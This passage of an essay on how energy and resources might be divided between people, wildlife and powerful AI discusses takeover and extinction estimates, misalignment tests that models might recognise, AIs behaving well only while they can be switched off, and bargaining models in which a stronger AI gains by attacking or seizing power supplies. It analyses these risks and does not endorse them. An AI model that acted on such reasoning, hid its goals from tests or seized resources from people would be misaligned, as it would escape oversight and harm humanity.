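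To estimate the chance that people survive the AI's industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep them alive, from its own values or from trade. He then allows about a 20 per cent chance that impatience, a race or incompetence makes a small motive insufficient, which leaves a 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 70 per cent chance of survival. The AI might also have a stronger motive or not want to expand quickly, which raises the estimate slightly.

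Altogether the chance of extinction comes to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die on average, so the expected share of people killed is

25 per cent + (0.75 × 35 per cent) ≈ 51 per cent

or about half of everyone alive. These numbers are judgements, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative. They have also moved a good deal. In the earlier discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then cut it to about 20 per cent. After publishing the notes, Greenblatt became gloomier again, with a 35 per cent chance that industrial expansion alone kills more than half of humanity. The chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend one part in ten billion of its resources on people, equal to six months' delay, was also only about 35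 per cent.

Christiano estimates about a 50 per cent chance of billions of deaths. Soares thinks people could survive on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he mostly cares about losing everything else they might have done with the universe. Shulman answers that most people care much more about whether they and their families are killed than about who controls other galaxies, so anyone who predicts near-certain death needs good evidence for it. Greenblatt thinks that whether the chance of extinction is 25 or 90 per cent should not much change what people do now. That seems right for decisions about preventing a takeover, because even a 25 per cent chance is far beyond any risk that people would accept from another technology.

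### What tests of present models can settle

Better evidence about AI's values would narrow the disagreement, but current tests provide little of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that they are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It says it could be wrong, for example because models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and because their tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

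METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's August report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agree that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low. Their main reason is that the models could not yet do enough harm, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

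Even a thorough test for misalignment would not settle whether a powerful AI would spare Earth. A model that lies to finish a task might still care enough about people to spare them if that meant giving up one part in 60 billion of its resources. Another might behave perfectly only because people can still retrain it or switch it off. A model that behaved well in all of 10,000 test cases could still fail in about 3 in 10,000 similar cases, and that estimate would not apply if it held all the power on Earth.

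Researchers could at least test whether a model would devote a fixed fraction of its resources to helping people or only a fixed amount, by giving it choices in which helping them takes more resources as its own resources grow. If the model kept helping as both grew a millionfold, that would be slight evidence for Greenblatt's view. But the choices would be imaginary, and a model able to take over the world would probably know that.

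## Rules for dividing the resources

Even if whoever holds power, human or AI, wants to give each party a share, they still need a rule for dividing the resources. How much each party gets under a rule depends on the total available. On Earth, the loose heat ceiling allows about 510 TW for all machines together. Away from Earth, the total could eventually approach the Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10^26 W. The table applies six rules to ten billion people and to AIs that use 1 kilowatt each.

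| Rule | Each person, from Earth's 510 TW | AI, from Earth's 510 TW | Each person, from the whole Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth for life, space for AI | 51 kW | 0 | 51 kW |
| A floor of 1 kW per person | 1 kW | 500 TW | 1 kW |
| 0.01 per cent for people | 5 W | 510 TW | 3.8 TW |
| Equal shares among people | 51 kW | 0 | 38,000 TW |
| Equal shares among people and AIs that copy themselves | 1 kW | 500 TW | 1 kW |
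| Everything to whoever gains most | 0 | 510 TW | 0 |

The AI column counts only the power AI would hold in its own right, not power that people could rent to it. When the Sun's whole output is divided, AI gets nearly all of it under every rule except equal shares among people. The rules therefore differ mainly in what they give people. Only the first rule provides for the biosphere, so the others would need a separate provision for its 1.7 × 10^17 W of sunlight.

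### Earth for life, space for machines

Dividing by place gives each party the region it can use best. Life gets Earth, the only planet it is adapted to, and machines get space, where sunlight is constant and there is far more room. This division is also easy to check, because locating a data centre is much easier than measuring its energy use.

But heat and light cross the boundary. A complete swarm near Mercury's orbit could warm Earth by about 72 °C despite staying far away from it. Dead satellites also cross the boundary when they fall from space and burn up in the atmosphere. The rule would work better if it limited effects as well as locations. For example, it could forbid anyone, anywhere, from taking more than 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight or adding more than 0.1 watts per square metre of heat.

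A strict version would also give AI nothing until industry in space could supply it, which might take decades. Until then, a looser version could let AI use any power under the cautious 51 TW ceiling that people didn't use.

People would eventually outgrow Earth too. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year for 500 years, it would be 145 times as large, and each person's share would fall from 51 kilowatts to about 350 watts, which is less than decent living energy.

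### Floors and fractions

A floor suits the biosphere, which needs a specific amount of light in a specific place, better than it suits people, whose idea of a decent life changes. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* lists several ways to support people who can no longer live on wages. Under universal basic services, the government supplies necessities such as food and housing. Under universal basic capital, it gives people assets such as shares in an index fund, and may restrict their sale. A sovereign wealth fund owns the assets itself and pays out the income. Payments from capital rise as the economy grows, so they work more like a fraction than a floor.

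The best-known argument for a small fraction comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A digital mind here is an AI with experiences or interests that matter morally. They compare giving everything to people, giving everything to digital minds that benefit more from it, and giving people 0.01 per cent. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the last option is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. They think it could also be more than 90 per cent as good for people as having everything, because the economy would be so large. From the whole Sun, each of ten billion people would get

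3.8 × 10^26 W × 0.0001 ÷ 10^10 = 3.8 × 10^12 W

or about a fifth of the power that all of humanity uses now. Nobody could use that much on Earth without overheating it, so people would have to spend most of it elsewhere.

While the economy is still on Earth, the same fraction would be a disaster. From 510 TW, it gives each person 5 watts, a twentieth of what a living body uses. It reaches 1 kilowatt only when the total passes 10^17 W, about 200 times the loose heat ceiling. Shulman and Bostrom have the later, much richer economy in mind, but people would have to survive until then. One remedy is to promise each person whichever is larger:

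share = the greater of 1 kW and (0.0001 × total power ÷ number of people)

The floor would protect people at first, and the fraction would take over once industry in space was large enough.

Giving each party a fraction also requires someone to measure the total. Astronomers know the Sun's output very accurately, but the owner of billions of collectors could under-report how much light they catch. The parties would have to agree whether to count the light collected or the useful power it provides. If the total included other galaxies, a 0.01 per cent share would be at least ten million stars per person, and checking the count could take billions of years. It would be easier to give people particular things, such as the Sun and the nearest thousand stars.

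### Using one eighth of the solar system

A limit on total use leaves some resources for later generations. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that humanity use at most one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while its economy grows exponentially. The other seven-eighths would be wilderness, which people could visit and study but not mine.

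They chose one eighth because a growing economy would go from there to using everything in just three doublings:

1/8 → 1/4 → 1/2 → 1

At 3.5 per cent growth a year, roughly the long-run rate for iron, use doubles every 20 years. People would then have 60 years to change to an economy that needed no new materials. Elvis and Milligan reject an earlier limit because small errors in the growth rate compound. After a century, use grows 19-fold at 3 per cent a year and 31-fold at 3.5 per cent.

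The limit would still allow a great deal of mining. One eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is over a million times Earth's known reserves. A million is about 20 doublings, so they estimate that people would reach the limit in about 400 years. They estimate that the Kuiper belt would add only about 60 years, but with the masses given earlier, it holds 50 times as much material as the asteroid belt and would add about 110 years.

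The 400-year estimate in effect starts space mining at the size of today's whole iron industry. If it started at 1,000 tonnes a year, it would need about 21 more doublings, or another 420 years. Growth could also be much faster than 3.5 per cent. If self-copying machines doubled their use every year, three doublings would give people only three years' warning. To get 60 years' warning at that rate, they would have to stop 60 doublings before the end:

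2.4 × 10^21 kg ÷ 2^60 ≈ 2,100 kg

In other words, they could take about two tonnes from the entire asteroid belt. One eighth is therefore a reasonable limit for an economy growing at about the usual rates, but not for one that AI has greatly accelerated. Elvis and Milligan would drop the limit if people had a reliable way to stop growth, and a fast-growing economy would need a way to do that from the start.

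The proposal excludes the Sun, so it doesn't limit the use of sunlight. A complete swarm of very light collectors would weigh about 4 × 10^21 kilograms, a tenth of what the limit would allow from Mercury alone. An AI could therefore obey the rule and still collect all the Sun's light. Applying the one-eighth limit to sunlight as well would cap total use at 4.8 × 10^25 W, but wouldn't settle how people and AI should divide that power.

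Elvis and Milligan would measure an eighth by surface area for planets and large moons, and by mass for most asteroids. Heavy use of one place could be balanced by restraint in another, and material from a special object such as Ceres might count double. Such exchanges would give mining companies an incentive to argue for whichever measure suited them. People also don't yet know what these bodies contain, and at the current rate of about 15 missions a decade, visiting each of the nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years.

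Existing law provides little to build on. O'Brien, in *Beyond UNISPACE*, quotes the Moon Treaty's ban on owning natural resources "in place", but argues that the treaty still allows people to own what they extract. The main spacefaring powers have not joined the treaty. According to The Space Review, a United Nations working group on space resources is studying how to share the benefits. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, sees no viable way at present to turn even widely accepted norms into binding law.

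Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize resources that nobody owns. It suggests agreements that take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule more easily before it restricts them. If space industry doubled every year, it would reach the 1 per cent trigger nearly seven years before it matched Earth's economy. The timing also depends on how the space economy is defined. Elvis and Milligan quote a figure of about $300 billion, which was already around 0.4 per cent of world output, but much of that was satellite television and other services used on Earth.

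### Equal shares and minds that can copy themselves

*Splitting the Sun Equally*, a post on an online forum, proposes dividing the Sun's output equally among nine billion people. Each person's share would be 4.3 × 10^16 W, a quarter of the sunlight Earth intercepts. Anyone could collect up to that amount for free. A company that wanted more would have to rent other people's shares, starting with the cheapest. AI could then use nearly all the sunlight, and people would receive the rent.

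The rent would probably come too late to help in the difficult early decades. If collectors caught 1 per cent of the sunlight, 99 per cent of the shares would be unrented, and their owners would compete to offer the lowest price. Shares would become valuable only when collectors took most of the light. Equal permits to release heat on Earth would be worth something much sooner. The post notes that the plan doesn't protect Earth's own sunlight, and suggests heavy fees for blocking it.

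Copying is a worse problem. Suppose AIs that use 1 kilowatt each also count as people, and any of them can make copies. Ten billion people on Earth start with 51 kilowatts each. Each new AI reduces everyone's share, until there are about 500 billion AIs and each share is 1 kilowatt. If better chips let an AI run on 20 watts, the number of AIs could keep growing until each share was 20 watts, a fifth of what a human body needs.

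Shulman and Bostrom point out that the same thing would happen to a basic income paid equally to people and digital minds. If each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies could also win elections. They think limits on copying could be fair even if AIs have the same moral status as people. If people could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes, governments would presumably limit how many they made. Parents might have to set aside enough money to support each child, or apply for a permit. Someone who made copies of themselves might have to share one vote with them.

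Another solution is to count everyone once. Foresight Institute's *Space development property rights legal considerations* notes that the headcount for a resource dividend would have to be instantaneous, because otherwise people would have children or migrate to gain shares. But anyone born after the count would depend on inheriting or buying a share.

Shares that people can sell may not stay equal for long. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes what its creators think should happen. In the scenario's epilogue, according to the critical post *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the rich buy up other people's claims to galaxies and create a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by today's standards. The post compares this with Russia in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply. It proposes shares that nobody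 can sell, lease or borrow against. This would prevent some trades that benefit both sides, but people already accept similar limits on selling pension rights.

The post also discusses giving out resources in stages, with perhaps 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. This would let later generations correct mistakes, but it would also give people a reason to copy themselves before each round. The post suggests treating all of someone's copies as one person. However, copies change as they live separate lives, and after a thousand years two of them might have no more in common than strangers.

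### Minds that gain more from each watt

One rule is to give resources to whoever benefits most, which would favor a hungry person over a rich one. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this rule would also require everyone to sacrifice themselves to a "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains more from any resource than others lose. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could be such beings, and prefer to call them "super-beneficiaries".

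One reason is that digital minds may need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one person needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life from the same energy. An AI that used 1 kilowatt would have no such advantage, because a person can live decently on about that much. If it used 5 watts, roughly what the estimated limit for ordinary silicon chips implies, the same kilowatt could run 200 AIs.

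Digital minds might also enjoy life more. Pain may have evolved to be stronger than pleasure because an animal can die in a fire within seconds, and no single meal gains it nearly as much as it would lose by dying. Designers could make minds without this imbalance. If welfare means getting what one wants, they could also make minds that are very easy to satisfy, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist.

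*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom combine two cases. A single mind might gain more from a resource than any person could, or many ordinary minds might gain more in total. The difference matters to anyone who thinks small benefits to many should not outweigh a great loss to one. They could refuse to let a human starve to please a billion AIs, but would find it harder to refuse a single AI whose need was greater than the human's.

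The simplest reply is that morality does not require people to give away everything they own whenever someone else would benefit more. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many ethical views support this reply, but they argue that the problem remains because governments still have to decide how to divide public money and resources that nobody owns yet.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that people have reason not to create beings with such strong claims. Not creating them would avoid the conflict, but it could also mean giving up a very large number of good lives. Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion of reserving a small fraction of resources for people is a compromise between these views. It also means that little would be lost if either moral view turned out to be wrong.

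### Whose claims count

So far, most AI has needed energy only because its owners wanted to use the AI. If that is the only reason, AI needs no share of its own, and people can decide how much of their own share to use for it. An AI with its own claim to energy would be entitled to some even if its owner would rather switch it off.

The main moral argument for such claims is that experience matters regardless of what produces it. Shulman and Bostrom say that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of cells and the other of silicon. They compare the opposite view with past excuses for mistreating other races and animals. Their principle is hard to apply because nobody knows whether any present AI has experiences, and AIs may differ from people in ways that matter.

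Safety is also a reason to give AIs property and contract rights, whether or not they are conscious. *AI rights for human safety*, which Peter Salib co-wrote, argues that AIs with goals of their own could come into violent conflict with people. If they could own property and make enforceable contracts, they might gain more from trade than from fighting. This works only while people have something worth trading for, or enough power to make a fight risky.

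A practical objection to giving each AI a share is that owners could exploit the rule. If owners controlled how the shares were spent, a company with a billion AIs would have a billion shares. Owners could also design AIs to ask for whatever the owners wanted. An AI's claim would therefore need to be separate from its owner's, with some independent way to find out what the AI itself would choose.

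Human rights may also be a poor model. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises a later list of principles by Bostrom and Shulman as too close to human rights declarations. A right to life usually means a right not to be killed, but a stored AI can be restarted, so its minimum claim might be only to safe storage. But Shulman and Bostrom worry that companies will routinely delete AIs to make room for newer versions. If those AIs have lives worth living, they could have a strong claim to more running time.

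Designers could try to make AIs that are happy for people to keep a privileged share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would be like genetically engineering children to obey their parents. They answer that whoever builds an AI has to give it some preferences, and that the AI might have no hidden wishes that its design would suppress. They also note that societies already protect minorities with expensive needs, including white rhinos.

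Many people think wildlife has claims of its own, apart from its usefulness to humans. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature legal rights, and in 2021 the country's highest court relied on them to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. If an AI's claim rests on the capacity to suffer, mammals and birds have a better case than any present AI, because the evidence that they can suffer is much stronger. In an open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) gives a reason to keep the biosphere that doesn't depend on suffering: doing so would probably take fewer resources than destroying it and later having to restore it.

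But equal shares would make no sense for wildlife. Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's topsoil contains 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, which are tiny worms. If each worm got the same share as a person, ten billion people together would get about 12 kilowatts of Earth's 510 terawatts. Individual animals also have conflicting interests, since a wolf must kill deer to live. Assigning claims to species or habitats instead of individuals avoids these problems, but it may do little for any particular animal.

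Some people who care about individual animals doubt that wild nature is worth preserving as it is. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a year, and in a stable population only about two of her young survive to replace her and her mate. If the others can feel anything, most of them have very short lives that end badly. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment in nature. In 2019, Ng and Zach Groff found an error in the original model and concluded that the balance could go either way. Since destroying ecosystems would be hard to reverse, such an uncertain conclusion is a weak basis for doing so, but it is a fair reason to study whether people could reduce wild animals' suffering without destroying their habitats.

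### Bargaining between different values

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* shows how bargaining can help deep ecologists, who want to keep nature intact, and animal welfarists, who want less suffering in it. If they fight and each side has an even chance of winning everything, each can expect 50 points out of 100. If they agree to reduce suffering in the ways that interfere least with nature, each gets 60 for certain.

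Bargaining works best when the parties want different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical case where most people want a familiar kind of utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

The same reasoning can lead to a division between Earth and space. Suppose people give 90 points to keeping Earth and its sunlight, and 10 to all the rest of the Sun's output. An AI gives 100 points to the whole output and values every watt equally. If each would have an even chance of winning a fight, each can expect 50 points from one. A standard rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, chooses the deal that maximises

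(people's points − 50) × (AI's points − 50)

Giving people Earth and the AI everything else scores 40 × 50 = 2,000. Giving people 1 per cent of the rest as well would raise their total to 90.1 but lower the AI's to 99, and the score would fall to about 1,965, so people get only Earth.

Under this deal, the AI gives up one part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight, so it would have enough reason to accept if its chance of losing everything in a fight were greater than that. With an open hole at Mercury's distance, the figure would be one in 73,000. But if the AI were certain to win, it would gain nothing from the deal. Shulman and Bostrom warn that dividing resources by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". Wildlife has nothing to bargain with, so it gets only what others demand on its behalf.

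Bargaining is also less useful when both sides want as many stars as possible for different purposes, because neither has anything it would gladly give up. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that they could still gain by each devoting some stars to a purpose they share. Suppose each side gets 1 point from a star used for its own purpose and 0.6 from a star used for the shared one. If each gives up one star to the shared purpose, both get 1.2 points instead of 1. They would need to trust each other or have some way to enforce the deal, because each would do even better if only the other contributed.

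Threats could undo these gains. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless Bob gives her resources. Bob is worse off whether he gives in or refuses. Forethought thinks that even a few such threats, if carried out, could outweigh much of the good that trade achieves, because some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than any benefit that would make up for them. A bargain over the solar system would therefore have to rule out threats before the parties divided anything.

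## Making a division last

A bargain that suits everyone on the day they sign it can still fail later. Suppose a company or an AI could gain G by taking more than its share. If the chance of being caught is p and the penalty is F, it has reason to keep to the agreement only if

G < p × F

The shares have to be measurable, or nobody can show that anyone has taken too much. Someone must be able to detect breaches and penalize them. The parties also need a way to revise the terms, because some of their forecasts will turn out wrong.

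Fast growth makes all of this harder. If an industry doubles every year, an inspector who visits every five years will find it 32 times as large as on the last visit. If a company in that industry grows at the same rate, a fixed fine that equals its yearly income today will be less than a thousandth of its yearly income in ten years.

### What an inspector could see

Land is the easiest share to check because satellites photograph most of it every few days in enough detail to show a data centre or a solar farm. Brazil has used satellite alerts against illegal clearing in the Amazon since 2004, and yearly deforestation fell from about 27,800 square kilometres that year to 4,600 in 2012. By 2021 it was back up to 13,000, after the government had weakened enforcement, even though the images were as good as ever.

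A gigawatt campus that gives off 250 watts per square metre stands out in infrared images, but the heat released across the whole planet is hard to measure. Satellite measurements of the energy Earth absorbs and emits can be wrong by several watts per square metre, far more than the cautious ceiling of 0.1. So inspectors would have to add up the fuel and electricity that each site used, which is simple for a site on a public grid but harder for a company with its own reactors.

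Satellites measure sunlight very accurately, but they would detect a swarm of solar collectors too late to give a useful warning. The Sun's output varies by about 0.1 per cent over its 11-year cycle, so an evenly spread swarm would have to block about that much sunlight before the loss could be distinguished from normal variation. It would then be collecting 19 billion times the power people use. If the swarm doubled every year, it would block 1 per cent, the most the biosphere could readily spare, just over three years later. Telescopes could find large collectors sooner, although the Sun's glare makes objects inside Earth's orbit hard to see. Monitoring the factories that make the collectors and the launchers that carry them into space would be a better way to enforce limits on sunlight use.

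Space materials are the hardest to check from a distance. Astronomers know the mass of the asteroid belt to within about 0.7 per cent, or 1.7 × 10^19 kilograms. Someone could remove thousands of times the mass of everything people have built without noticeably changing the estimate. Inspectors would need access to the mines, or at least a count of the cargo leaving them.

### The record of existing limits

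Limits have worked well where a government can meter use and collect fines. The United States has capped sulphur dioxide from power stations since 1995. Instruments in the chimneys record emissions continuously, and the law set an automatic fine of $2,000, rising with inflation, for each excess ton. Nearly all plants have complied. Emissions have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1990, though cheap gas and later rules also helped.

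Countries are harder to fine. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, when it was on course to miss its target, and it faced no penalty. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a better record. Its members restrict trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and can tighten limits without negotiating a new treaty. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was still making CFC-11, a banned chemical used in foam. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

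Fishing quotas help if regulators set them low enough. In 2008, Christopher Costello and colleagues compared more than 11,000 fisheries and found that those which gave each fisher a share of the catch were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others. But the cod off Newfoundland collapsed in the early 1990s despite quotas, because scientists had overestimated the stock and ministers were slow to cut catches.

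Fixed shares can also come to exceed the supply. Seven American states divided the Colorado River in 1922 on the basis of some unusually wet years. Their shares and Mexico's later one add up to about 20 cubic kilometres of water a year, but the river has carried about 15 since 2000. In Australia's Murray–Darling basin, most users instead have a right to a fraction of the available water. This keeps total allocations within the supply, although regulators have struggled to stop illegal pumping.

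Among these examples, protected areas have the weakest enforcement. In 2018 Kendall Jones and colleagues found that a third of the world's protected land was under intense human pressure, such as farming, roads or towns. A government can meet a target of 30 per cent by designating protected areas, without leaving much more room for wildlife.

### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. According to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), 13 would have helped developers or expressed support for them. Voters rejected all 13 and approved 27 that limited data centres or opposed them. They rejected the remaining measure, a review requirement for certain developments in Harwood, North Dakota. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a description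 of all 41 as restrictions, which is wrong about the 13.

The approved measures included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. Nine of the 41 measures had no legal force. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, also in Ohio, requires developers of very large data centres to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about electricity bills and land use, and Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that they were also worried about pollution.

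Such votes can protect a town's land, water and air, and give it something to bargain with. They do much less to limit AI's total use of energy. The United States has nearly 20,000 towns and cities. If 99 out of 100 suitable ones refuse a gigawatt campus, the developer can build it in the hundredth, where it will release just as much heat. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers built many just across the border in Johor, Malaysia.

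Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) notes that city restrictions lack the force of a state or national ban. But wider limits are harder to pass. Maine's legislature voted to pause data centre construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill while conceding that a pause would be "appropriate", according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. Local votes can also end up in court. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a 1.3-gigawatt data centre is under construction, business groups challenged a referendum that had passed by two to one, according to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S*.

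Enough local refusals could still slow construction and push national governments to act. But even a national ban would leave developers free to build abroad, and a watt released in Malaysia counts the same towards the planet's heat ceiling as one released in Ohio. A cap on total heat would need nearly every country that could host AI on a large scale to join.

### Space law

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon, planets or asteroids, and makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. It does not clearly settle who owns mined material. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws that let companies own what they extract. The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles that more than 50 countries have signed, also treat mining as compatible with the treaty. Neither the treaty, these laws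 nor the accords limit how much anyone can take.

No country has claimed a planet or an asteroid, but this is weak evidence that the treaty would hold, since nobody could yet have made money by breaking it. The one well-known payment for damage from space was small. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about C$6 million and eventually received C$3 million. Members can also leave the treaty with a year's notice, and a fast-growing space industry could double in size in that time.

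### Promises between unequal parties

All these limits assume that somebody can punish a breach. If AI became much stronger than people, perhaps nobody could. In *AI rights for human safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein imagine a war between people and AIs that destroys 20 per cent of all resources, with an even chance of victory for each side. Each can expect half of the remaining 80 per cent, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40 per cent. More generally, if the AI wins with probability w and the war destroys a fraction c of everything, the most that people can keep without giving the AI a reason to fight is

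1 − w(1 − c)

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 20 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 20 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

An equal split is stable when the two sides are equally strong, but at 90 per cent the AI expects more from war. Even if it promised sincerely to keep to the split, the promise gives it no reason to accept less than it could take, unless it cares about keeping promises. This is the commitment problem. It makes war more likely even before the balance of power shifts, because people who foresee the shift have a reason to attack while they can still win, and the AI has a reason to expect that.

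The Cherokee, for example, signed treaties with the United States when it was still weak, and in 1832 they won a case in its Supreme Court. The government forced them off their land in 1838 anyway, and thousands died.

Even 0.02 per cent of the Sun's output is more than 400,000 times the sunlight Earth intercepts, so in the table's worst case people could still, in principle, keep Earth. But people's share would keep shrinking as the AI grew stronger, and under the formula it could fall below the amount Earth intercepts. People could try to raise c by building a system that would destroy the AI's industry if the AI attacked. But a much stronger AI could probably disable that system, and an accident with it might be as bad as a war.

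Shorter deals are easier to trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon, rather than deals that rely on people's long-term promises. Such a deal might pay an AI immediately for useful work, but it cannot guarantee people and other species the sunlight they will need for as long as they live on Earth.

### Whether property would keep the peace

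Salib and Goldstein base their case for AI property and contract rights on a game in which each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

The two sides cannot secure peace by signing a contract, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a serious breach. Promising not to switch AIs off does not help much either, because people would lose something by keeping the promise, so AIs would expect them to break it. Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain from each exchange, and a court can enforce a contract for a vaccine or a month of computing time. Suppose trade brings each side an extra 500 points a year, while a surprise attack brings the attacker 2,000 points once. Peace is then worth more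 to any side that expects to trade for longer than four years.

Peace is still not certain in this version of the game, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because any of these rights could upset the balance of power.

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails if energy is what limits AI. People need energy too, so AIs would then gain by seizing the power supply and letting people starve. They suggest that a powerful AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors. But fusion adds heat to the Earth, so more reactors would not help once AI had reached the heat ceiling. Trade would therefore be least reliable while AI was at or near Earth's limits and had not yet moved much of its industry to space.

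A reader of *AI rights for human safety* asked whether AIs with property would soon own everything. One of the authors replied that this depends on whether people stay better, or at least relatively better, at producing something. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs might respect people's property even if those people did no work at all. Other Americans could outvote and outfight Alaska and take its trillion dollars of wealth, but everyone else would then wonder who was next, and investment would suffer. AIs might leave people's property alone for the same reason.

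In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan objects that AIs could draw an obvious line by excluding everyone who produces nothing and leaving the rest alone. Assadi answers that today's useful AIs will themselves become obsolete, so they would not want that rule. His answer is weaker if owners can upgrade old AIs instead of replacing them, though he asks why people could not be upgraded too.

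Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI comes to dominate, or if AIs can coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules. Assadi treats the evidence on whether improvements in AI software would feed on themselves as roughly even, but puts the chance of a software explosion, which could produce a dominant AI, at only 5 to 10 per cent because it would have to happen without new chips or outside data. Assadi also argues that breaking the treaties with the Cherokee made later negotiations with other tribes harder and worsened costly wars. That may be true, but it did not stop the government from breaking the treaties and keeping the land.

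*On owning galaxies* is more sceptical and calls the idea that today's shares will one day buy galaxies a failure of imagination. One commenter replies that property could survive if AI keeps following its makers' instructions. Either way, property protects only what somebody owns. Owning a house gives no right to a cool climate or to the Sun's light, and wildlife owns nothing. Earth's sunlight and its limited capacity to shed heat would need legal protection of their own before AIs had a reason to respect them as property.

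### Drifting apart

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* describes how a division could last without enforcement. It predicts that a superintelligence would want resources people barely value, move to places such as orbit or the asteroids, and trade with people less and less. People would go back to farming, care and crafts, and might eventually feel as if superintelligence had never happened. On this view, the danger is forcing the two economies to stay together.

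A commenter asks how people would survive before the AI learned to do without Earth's resources, when it might block out the Sun for a few years to get more computing power. The post's author agrees that the transition would be extremely dangerous, and that separation could fail if the AI ran short of resources early on. An early shortage is likely, because any industry in space has to start with chips, metals and launches from Earth. Both economies would also still need energy, since all computing uses it. A patient AI may eventually separate from the human economy, but people would need protection until then.

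### Losing a share without a breach

People could also lose their share even if every party kept to the rules. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60 per cent of its income. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, firms could earn more by supplying other AI-run firms than by supplying people, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could then use their profits to influence the law in ways that raised those profits further.

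In the milder version, people grow richer but have less and less say in the economy. In the severe version, they can no longer afford land, energy and raw materials, or the goods they depend on disappear. For example, a farmer might keep all their land and still fail because nobody finds it worthwhile to make spare tractor parts.

An agreement's own procedure for revision could have the same effect. Suppose people hold half of the permits to release heat, and a lawful review each year moves 2 per cent of what they have left to AI. After a century they would have

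0.5 × 0.98^100 ≈ 0.07

or 7 per cent of the total, although no single review changed much. One safeguard is to make the terms harder to loosen than to tighten. For example, a simple majority could lower the heat ceiling, while raising it or cutting the human floor would take a two-thirds vote in a referendum. This works only while governments still obey the results of votes.

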